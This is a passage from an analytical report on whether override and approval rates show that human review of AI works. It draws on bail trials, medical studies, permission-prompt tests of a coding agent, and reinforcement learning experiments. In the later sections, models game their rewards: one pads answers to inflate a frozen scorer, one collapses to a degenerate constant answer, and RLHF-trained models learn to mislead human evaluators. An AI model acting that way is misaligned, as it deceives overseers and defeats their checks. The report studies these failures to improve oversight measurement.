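The director of team C has the harder question of whether the reviewers do better or worse than the AI would alone. To answer it exactly, a bank would need to know how loans would have turned out for applicants whom the AI would accept but the officers refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on this comparison, but in Dane County the bounds were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges on missed court dates and on new violent offences.

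Other methods need stronger assumptions or more varied data. One fills in the missing outcomes from similar cases, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a judge may have acted on information that the record lacks. Defendants who look alike in the data may have looked different in court, so the analyst may be able to give only a range. The method in *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would hold, which reveals more outcomes. This method would not help an office whose reviewers all decide alike.

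### Measures that separate right advice from wrong

Researchers who study AI advice use the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). As rates, these are 1 − h and f, which the override rate combines. Eight of the 22 also reported how often people agreed with the AI, which an approval rate measures, but Raees and Papangelis do not count agreement as evidence of appropriate reliance.

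Another ten studies used a pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. These require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the original answer.

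It matters to record a person's answer before they see the AI's advice because people often reach the same answer on their own. In Dane County, judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation made the choice it recommended in 70% of hearings. Without that initial answer, a log would count all such agreement as acceptance of the AI's advice.

Schemmer and colleagues used their measures in an experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants accepted correct advice in 30% of the cases where they had started out wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the first figure to 39%, a borderline significant increase, while the second figure, at 69%, did not change significantly. A count of how often people changed their minds could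 not have distinguished this from a general increase in compliance. The result may not carry over to an office, because the participants were online workers and the researchers had picked reviews on which the AI was right only half the time.

Separate measures also help decide what to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes losses from relying on the AI too much or too little from losses from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The paper's benchmark is a rational decision-maker facing the same task. A simpler benchmark for the three teams is a reviewer who makes the same number of overrides but places them perfectly. With 50 perfectly placed overrides, team B would have had 50 errors instead of 140, so 90 of its errors come from overriding the wrong cases. It may need better evidence on the screen or more training. Team C would still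 have had 40 of its 50 errors even if its overrides had been perfectly placed, so its main problem is that it overrides too often.

A single summary score loses some of this detail. Schoeffer and colleagues propose one that runs from 0, the worst possible result at a given override rate, to 1, the best. Team A scores 1, team B 0.1 and team C 0.5. A reader who sees only team C's score could easily miss that the team's review multiplied the AI's errors by five.

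All of these measures need the right answer for every case they score. Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures also needs the person's initial decision, which adds work to each case. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions don't include this initial step, and that people may stick to their first answer. Experience with the measures outside the laboratory is limited, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. An office could still apply them to a sample of claims whose right answers it had established independently. Experiments with known right answers have measured catch rates directly, and many of the rates are low.

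### A proposal to record what became of each output

Some of the difficulty is that many systems do not record overrides at all. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes a way to measure from usage logs how far a workforce has taken up an AI tool. The current version looks at how often people use the tool, how long their sessions are and whether tasks succeed. For systems in which people review an AI agent's work, Young suggests also recording which of five things happened to each piece of work:

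- the AI completed it without review
- a person reviewed and accepted it
- a person overrode it
- the system escalated it to a person by design
- someone abandoned it partway through

Young acknowledges a weakness in the existing version. If the AI completes more and more work that nobody examines, the log will show high completion, few escalations and no overrides. Young calls this rubber-stamping and writes that it is what "the present instrument would score most favorably".

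The five categories would be an improvement because they separate unreviewed work from accepted work. But if someone clicked *accept* without reading, unreviewed work would be logged as accepted, and the log would look healthier. The categories also don't measure correctness. Teams A, B and C would each have 950 accepted outputs and 50 overridden ones, so the new records would not distinguish them. Young mentions override accuracy as a companion to the override rate, but calculating it would again require knowing the right answers.

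The proposal is also untested. The existing version has been run only on simulated groups of 167 users, and Young designed the problems these groups displayed together with the thresholds for detecting them. The five categories have not been implemented even in simulation. Young explains that there were no suitable published figures to base a simulation on, and that recognising an override often means linking a later human action to an earlier AI output, which many systems do not do. Young also warns that the scores will probably degrade if organisations turn them into targets. Young is affiliated with the firm PolyWise Partners and uses the paper to invite companies to take part in trials, so there is some interest in seeing the method adopted.

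### Using the override rate to decide where to look

Override rates can still reveal some kinds of bad review if there is an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing the two rates, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. The share of the AI's errors that review catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a caseworker overrides 1% of its outputs, the caseworker has caught at most a tenth of its mistakes. At the other extreme, an override rate above twice the error rate means that review adds more errors than it removes. A rate between these extremes is compatible with both good and bad review.

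The number of cases matters too. If the AI makes mistakes in 1% of its outputs, a batch of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none, and a careful reviewer would then have nothing to override.

Differences between reviewers are most informative when the office allocates cases at random. Everyone then faces roughly the same AI error rate, so a large and persistent gap in override rates must come from how people review. Suppose one caseworker overrides 1% of outputs and a colleague overrides 8%. The colleague could be catching most of the AI's mistakes or overriding at random, and someone has to read the files to find out. Over 100 cases each, a gap like this may be chance, since a reviewer whose long-run rate is 5% will typically make from 1 to 9 overrides in 100. Over 1,000 cases each, chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the office gives its hardest claims to its most experienced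 staff, the comparison is much weaker, because the AI may make more mistakes on those claims.

A sudden change in the override count is also worth investigating. A jump might mean that an update made the model worse, that training made caseworkers better at spotting mistakes, or that a manager asked for more overrides. Comparing the date of the jump with the dates of updates, training sessions and new instructions would help narrow down the cause.

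A steady override rate is harder to interpret than a jump. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 10% while caseworkers tire and catch 30% of its errors instead of 60%, never overriding a correct decision. They still make 30 overrides per 1,000 cases, so an alarm triggered by changes in the override rate would not go off, even though the number of missed errors rises from 20 to 70.

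## Experiments on human reviewers

Experimenters, unlike an office that handles real claims, can decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong and then count how many of those errors reviewers catch. Researchers have run such experiments on software testers and doctors. In Dane County, they tested judges by randomising which cases came with a tool's advice. The results vary a good deal, but most offer little support for relying on approval logs.

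### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model writes and runs software for a user. Under manual review, the user sees a permission prompt before a command runs and approves or rejects the command. The largest test of how well people do this appears in Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The post explains why new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second automated check) screens commands and blocks the risky ones.

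Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The planted prompt was a seeded case, which organisations can also use as a routine control.

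Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier alone.

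Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could also explain the drop, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the planted command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

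With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working in their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer who is responsible for a company's database may look harder, which would make 13.6% too low. But people who know they are being evaluated usually have a reason to take more care, which would make it too high.

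Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing manual review with its own feature. It doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, or how often the classifier blocked safe ones in the same experiment. Those rates matter because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company still recommends that people review the AI's actions before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve customers).

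### The approval rate in ordinary use

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate could therefore be this high even if users reviewed every prompt carefully.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous (Anthropic gives no figure) and that users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. If these users started catching every dangerous prompt and changed nothing else, the approval rate would fall from 97% to about 96.91%. A manager who saw that change would have no reason to suspect that users had been missing about six dangerous prompts out of seven. A drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would be even harder to see, because it would raise the approval rate by about a hundredth of a percentage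 point.

Under the same assumption, fewer than one in 200 rejections would be cases where a user caught a dangerous command. Users would have rejected the rest for some other reason, perhaps because they preferred a different approach.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the AI presents for approval. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible. But asking for another plan is also an ordinary part of the work when a harmless plan isn't what the user wanted. Nobody planted bad plans to test how many users would notice them, so the rejection rate doesn't show what share of bad plans users catch.

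The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If the people most inclined to approve everything stop seeing prompts, the approval rate for the remaining prompts could fall, which would look like an improvement even though users were reviewing less.

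Anthropic also has some evidence on harm from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

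### Judges with and without a risk score

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is closer to real oversight because its judges were deciding about people who had just been arrested. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score three risks: that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return.

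*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a court clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, the judge decided without them. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. This produced two groups with similar backgrounds, although the assignment was not strictly random.

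The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and ties to the area. A judge who overrode the tool may therefore have had a good reason that a log of scores and decisions would not contain.

Judges can make two kinds of error here. They can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A court can count the first kind but not the second, so the researchers compared the two groups as the bank did with its loans. If more of the people who would commit no crime receive a signature bond in one group, correspondingly fewer of them face needless bail. Imai and colleagues published these counts for new crimes:

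| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 202 (21.3%) | 211 (22.4%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 503 (53.1%) | 494 (52.4%) |
| Cash bail | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) |
| All cases | 948 | 943 |

With the score, the visible errors were 1.1 percentage points lower. The share of people who received a signature bond and committed no crime was 0.7 points higher, so needless bail must have been about 0.7 points lower. Together, errors fell by slightly under two points. But the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be chance, and a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the characteristics of each case, and found no significant effect on either kind of error.

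Judges gave 705 signature bonds in each group, but equal totals can hide changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

An override log would have recorded that judges who saw the score overrode 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail (48%) and 70 of 613 recommendations for a signature bond (11%). To some extent this was vigorous, independent review. The overrides must have done more good than harm on missed court dates and violent offences, since the tool alone would have made more errors on both. But judges who never saw the advice disagreed with it even more often and made about as many errors. The high override rate reflected how harsh the tool was, so a director could not infer from it that consulting the tool had improved anyone's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues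 also estimated that an ideal rule for when to show judges the score would have cut their error rate by only about one percentage point, compared with never showing it.

These figures come from roughly the first 40% of cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's advice. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. Yet across all scores, a new crime followed in 28% of cases where the judge had the tool's report and 27% where the judge did not, a difference that was not significant. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before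 trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. A metric of agreement with the tool would therefore have shown an improvement, even though none of these outcomes improved significantly.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the flat outcomes. The scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail may have had little influence on what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. If so, even much better decisions would hardly have changed the crime figures, so flat outcomes are only weak evidence about decision quality. The lawyers on both sides also saw the tool's report. If some of them told their clients about it, the advice could have affected behaviour directly, and the statistical method assumes it did not.

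These results are not unusual for the courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far changed bail and sentencing outcomes only modestly, if at all.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Medical experiments can measure acceptance of wrong advice more directly, because the researchers know the diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved.

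The published counts also show how well the doctors reviewed the AI's advice. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). It was right in the other 644, and the doctors finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them, a false override rate of about 10%. The advice improved the doctors' decisions, but they still made 128 errors with it, whereas the AI alone would have made 92. An office that only compared its staff with and without AI would see the improvement but miss that their review added errors overall.

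The citations had a large influence on the doctors' decisions. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Trusting the sources was reasonable, because the AI's answer was right 93% of the time on questions where most of the doctors judged that a source supported it, compared with 66% on other questions. But a log showing that a reviewer had opened and assessed the evidence would be weak proof of a sound decision, since doctors gave up a right answer after assessing the evidence in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI.

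Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers came with convincing sources, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. The groups were also small, so the true rate behind the 8 in 23 could plausibly be between 17% and 53%. The participants answered exam questions and had no patient to examine.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a bigger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many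 would be wrong, so the results are limited evidence of what would happen in a real hospital.

A recent trial in lung pathology found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. This counts harm rather than acceptance, so the pathologists may have accepted more of the 120 wrong answers. The paper also presents the model itself, and the model's developers have an interest in showing that it is safe. The result is still a reasonable counterexample to the idea that reviewers accept whatever an AI tells them. The AI's error rate also matters, because even careless review can do only limited damage when the AI is wrong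 about 2% of the time.

### Time pressure and the effort of disagreeing

Working conditions can change the quality of review without changing the logged counts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. In 29 of these cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments) it replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7% does not measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice.

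Under time pressure, the rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7%, but the experts' final estimates were less accurate. A director who tracked only how often staff deferred to the AI would have concluded that the deadline did no harm. Filtering left the sample too small for the planned statistical tests, so the comparison is descriptive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Following the advice to record a reason for every override may therefore discourage staff from correcting mistakes if approving takes only one click. An office could reduce this risk by asking for a reason for some approvals as well, though the experiment did not test that.

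*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper, proposes monitoring override rates in public agencies and treating an official who never overrides the system, or who seems to do so at random, as evidence that meaningful oversight is missing. A complete lack of overrides is sound evidence if the official has handled enough cases for the AI to have made some mistakes. But the test is easy to pass. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts, so they would pass even if they caught no more dangerous commands than the testers did. And an auditor cannot tell random overrides from well-chosen ones without knowing the right answers. The paper also suggests auditing for approvals that come too fast for anyone to have checked the output. That would identify some rubber-stamping, although the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study looked at the evidence and still went wrong.

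### The missing experiment on targets

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone rewarded the reviewers for reaching a set rate of overrides or agreement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that researchers generally regard over-reliance as unintentional. A tester who clicked *approve* on a dangerous command was probably inattentive and had no metric to game. These experiments are therefore good evidence that approval and override rates are poor proxies even when they aren't targets, but not evidence for Goodhart's prediction that making a good proxy a target makes it worse.

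Testing that prediction would take a different experiment, in which an office randomly assigned caseworkers to work with or without a quota of, say, 5% overrides and gave both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. If the quota made people read more carefully, they would override more of the wrong recommendations and still few of the right ones. If it only made them pad their numbers, most of the additional overrides would be of right recommendations. The experimenter would also have to keep the caseworkers from recognising the planted recommendations, because anyone who could spot them could easily look diligent.

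## Experiments on models: confidence, approval and written reasons

Goodhart's prediction is easier to test on AI models than on caseworkers, because developers already train models to raise a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is the model's own confidence, researchers can train the model to raise a signal that organisations log, and count its correct answers as training continues. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026.

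### What makes a confidence score useful

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the claims to which it gives a score of 0.80, it should get about 80% right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts past cases into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

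calibration error = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence may still be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The Brier score is sensitive to this problem as well as to poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

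Suppose two models each get 80% of claims right. Model 1 gives every claim a confidence of 0.80. Model 2 gives 0.95 to three quarters of the claims and 0.35 to the rest, and is right that often in each group. Both have a calibration error of 0. Model 1's Brier score is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

The same calculation for model 2 gives 0.0475 on the claims it is confident about and 0.2275 on the others, so its Brier score is

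0.75 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.2275 = 0.0925

Suppose the benefits office lets any recommendation with a confidence above 0.90 take effect without a caseworker. None of model 1's claims pass, so caseworkers review all of them. With model 2, 750 of 1,000 claims pass, with an error rate of 5%. Caseworkers review the other 250, which contain about 160 of the model's 200 mistakes. If somebody raises all of model 2's scores to 0.95, every claim passes and all 200 mistakes take effect.

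| | Claims passed automatically | Error rate among them | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | none passed | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model 2 | 75% | 5% | 0 | 0.0925 |
| Model 2 with every score at 0.95 | 100% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.1825 |

In the log, average confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.95 and caseworkers would handle no claims, which a director might well take for progress. Both accuracy measures get worse, but nobody can calculate either without the right answers. A supplier that the office pays for each claim handled automatically could make this change with one line of code.

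Some inflation is reversible. If the supplier raised scores of 0.95 to 0.99 and scores of 0.35 to 0.91, the claims would stay in the same order, and the office could restore the old split by raising its threshold to 0.95. It would still need a sample of claims with known correct answers to find out that the threshold should change. Once every score is the same, no threshold can separate the doubtful claims from the others.

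### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally requires an answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the key with a measure called self-certainty. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the whole answer. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and the training favoured the answers with higher self-certainty than the rest.

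Using confidence as the training target worked surprisingly well. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. Training with the answer key raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test not used in training, the confidence target raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the mathematics answer key lowered it to 8.5%. So confidence was a good proxy for correctness here.

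The result depended on which model supplied the confidence scores. In the main experiment, the model being trained also supplied the scores, so the scorer changed as the model did. When Zhao and his team instead used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the model in training learned after about 100 steps (rounds of adjustment) to inflate its score by adding a second, already solved problem after its answer. The frozen scorer gave this easy extra text very high confidence, which raised the average. Answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The team did not see this behavior when the scorer changed along with the model.

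Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, are less optimistic about the method. They trained the same base model on the same 7,500 problems with the same reward, and its accuracy rose for 20 steps before falling below where it started:

| Training steps | MATH500 accuracy | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 260 | 291 |
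| 20 | 58.3% | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 52.6% | 261 | 261 |
| 60 | 49.6% | not given | not given |
| 80 | 45.4% | not given | not given |

(The paper prints the last total for step 40 as 235, but it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Its own breakdown adds up to 261, which also matches the accuracy of 52.6%.)

The last column shows that the early gain came from formatting. The test counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box, which the model often failed to do at first. After 20 steps it almost always used the box, so its accuracy rose by 6 points even though it found two fewer right answers than before. Format matters to users, but the model had not become better at mathematics, and after step 20 its mathematics got worse.

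Zhang and colleagues attribute both phases to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which a model uses when it reconsiders a step. Slightly less rechecking helped the model finish, but further training removed rechecking that it needed. In one of their examples, the model before training found the correct remainder in a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 80 steps of training on a closely related measure of certainty, the model added up the same terms wrongly, gave −5x + 3, and stopped without checking.

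It isn't clear why the two teams' results differ so much. The decline was also far from universal within *No Free Lunch*. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over the 80 steps and was still improving. A 4-billion-parameter model started at 59.1% and finished at 78.8% under one measure of certainty and 52.2% under another. The chat version of Qwen2.5-3B, which started with higher certainty, fell from 63.6% to 49.6% without any early gain.

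### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Another way to train a model without an answer key is to ask it the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. This worked as well as training with the answer key on two of the three sets of training problems, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on all three.

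The hardest training set had about 17,400 problems. Accuracy on new problems kept pace with ordinary training at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every question, surrounded by incoherent text. This earned a high reward because the model's answers always matched each other. Someone who monitored only the rate of agreement would have seen the best figures of the run just as the model stopped being useful.

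He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on certainty and on agreement, and found the same rise and fall with all of them, though the collapse came at different times. They also proved that these rewards push a model towards whatever it already tends to answer. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 60% of its attempts, rewarding the most common answer will push that towards 100%. If it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45%, the same reward will push the right answer towards 0%. Training therefore helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others, and the two kinds of problem can't be told apart during training because no outside information about correctness is used.

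According to He and colleagues, the timing of the collapse depends much more on how well the model's initial confidence tracked correctness than on the details of the training. An office's metrics probably behave the same way, so one that tracks decision quality closely should stay reliable under more pressure than one that barely tracks it.

Collapse is also avoidable. Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay it:

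- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the problems for this was enough.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which showed no collapse after three passes through the data.
- They fixed the "correct" answers in advance, using the original model's most common answer to each problem.

The last of these is consistent with the frozen scorer experiment, where fixing the standard made things worse, because a stored answer is harder to exploit than a frozen scorer. The frozen scorer scored each new text the model wrote, so the model could learn to write text that scored well. With a stored answer, the model can earn the reward only by giving that answer. However, some of the stored answers are wrong, and the model learns those too.

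Very small sets of problems were also safe. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it soon settled on one answer per problem and gave it nearly every time. Every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the model to change. They report the same for small sets generally, even when the answers the model gave most often at the start are all wrong.

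These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that a useful signal can stop being useful because it is rewarded. They measured correctness throughout, so they show the signal working at first and then failing under pressure. But the pressure was extreme, because the models were rewarded only for confidence or agreement, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A developer who added a little confidence to a reward based mainly on right answers would apply much less pressure. The models were also small and are now old, and the tasks were mostly mathematics problems, which, unlike many benefits claims, have one right answer.

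### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Developers can usefully reward a model's stated confidence if the reward compares that confidence with the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and its stated confidence became far more accurate.

They began from a defect in ordinary training, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model loses nothing under this reward by guessing, or by being certain about a guess. So they also asked the model for a confidence q, and subtracted its Brier penalty:

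reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

To see why this encourages honesty, let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The stated confidence q affects only the first term on the right-hand side, which is smallest when q = p. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.16 when it states 0.80 and 0.1825 when it states 0.95. A scoring rule is called proper if misreporting cannot improve the expected score.

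Some penalties look sensible but are not proper, such as the unsquared distance between the confidence and the outcome. Under this penalty, the model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for stating 0.80, but only 0.2 for stating 1. It would learn to state a confidence of 1 whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The part of the reward for being right matters too. On average, the whole reward comes to

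p² − (q − p)²

so an honest model earns p², and does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. If the reward consisted of the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that it knew to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that this could happen under earlier methods that rewarded calibration only.

Some proper scoring rules fail even when the reward also counts correctness. A common example is the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would gain 0.5 on average for correctness but lose about 0.69 through the logarithmic penalty. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer, which scores 0. With the Brier score, the same honest guess scores 0.25 on average.

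The team tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model had real reason to be unsure. They then tried the trained models on six other sets of questions:

| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
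|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for honest confidence lowered accuracy on the training task by less than a percentage point. The middle row is more worrying for an office that logs confidence scores, because after training for right answers alone, a randomly chosen right answer was no more likely than a randomly chosen wrong one to have the higher stated confidence. An automatic-approval threshold on those scores would have sorted cases no better than chance. With the Brier term, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

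Asking the model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so it was a poor substitute for rewarding honesty. Training a second model to predict when the first was right worked much better, with an error of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on other tasks. This could suit an office that cannot retrain the model it bought, but the office would have to run both models and supply correct answers to train the second.

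An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, because it means stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. The trained model could also be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. A bank whose applicants differ from the developer's test cases should not assume that the scores are calibrated for those applicants.

Honesty is also no longer guaranteed if anything else depends on the score. Suppose a supplier adds a bonus for each claim whose confidence passes 0.90. If a claim has an 80% chance of being right, overstating the confidence as just over 0.90 lowers the model's expected reward by about 0.01, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, so even a bonus of 0.02 would more than make up for it. For a claim with a 35% chance, the reduction is about 0.30, so a small bonus wouldn't be enough. The model would first overstate its confidence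 in claims just below the threshold, and the average calibration error might hardly change.

### Training a model to win approval

Many chatbots learn from people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and reward the first model for answers that the second model predicts people will like.

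*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effects of training on human approval when evaluators can't easily tell whether an answer is right. The models answered questions and wrote programs, and people judged the results. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, so judging the models by their approval rate would have wrongly counted the training as a success.

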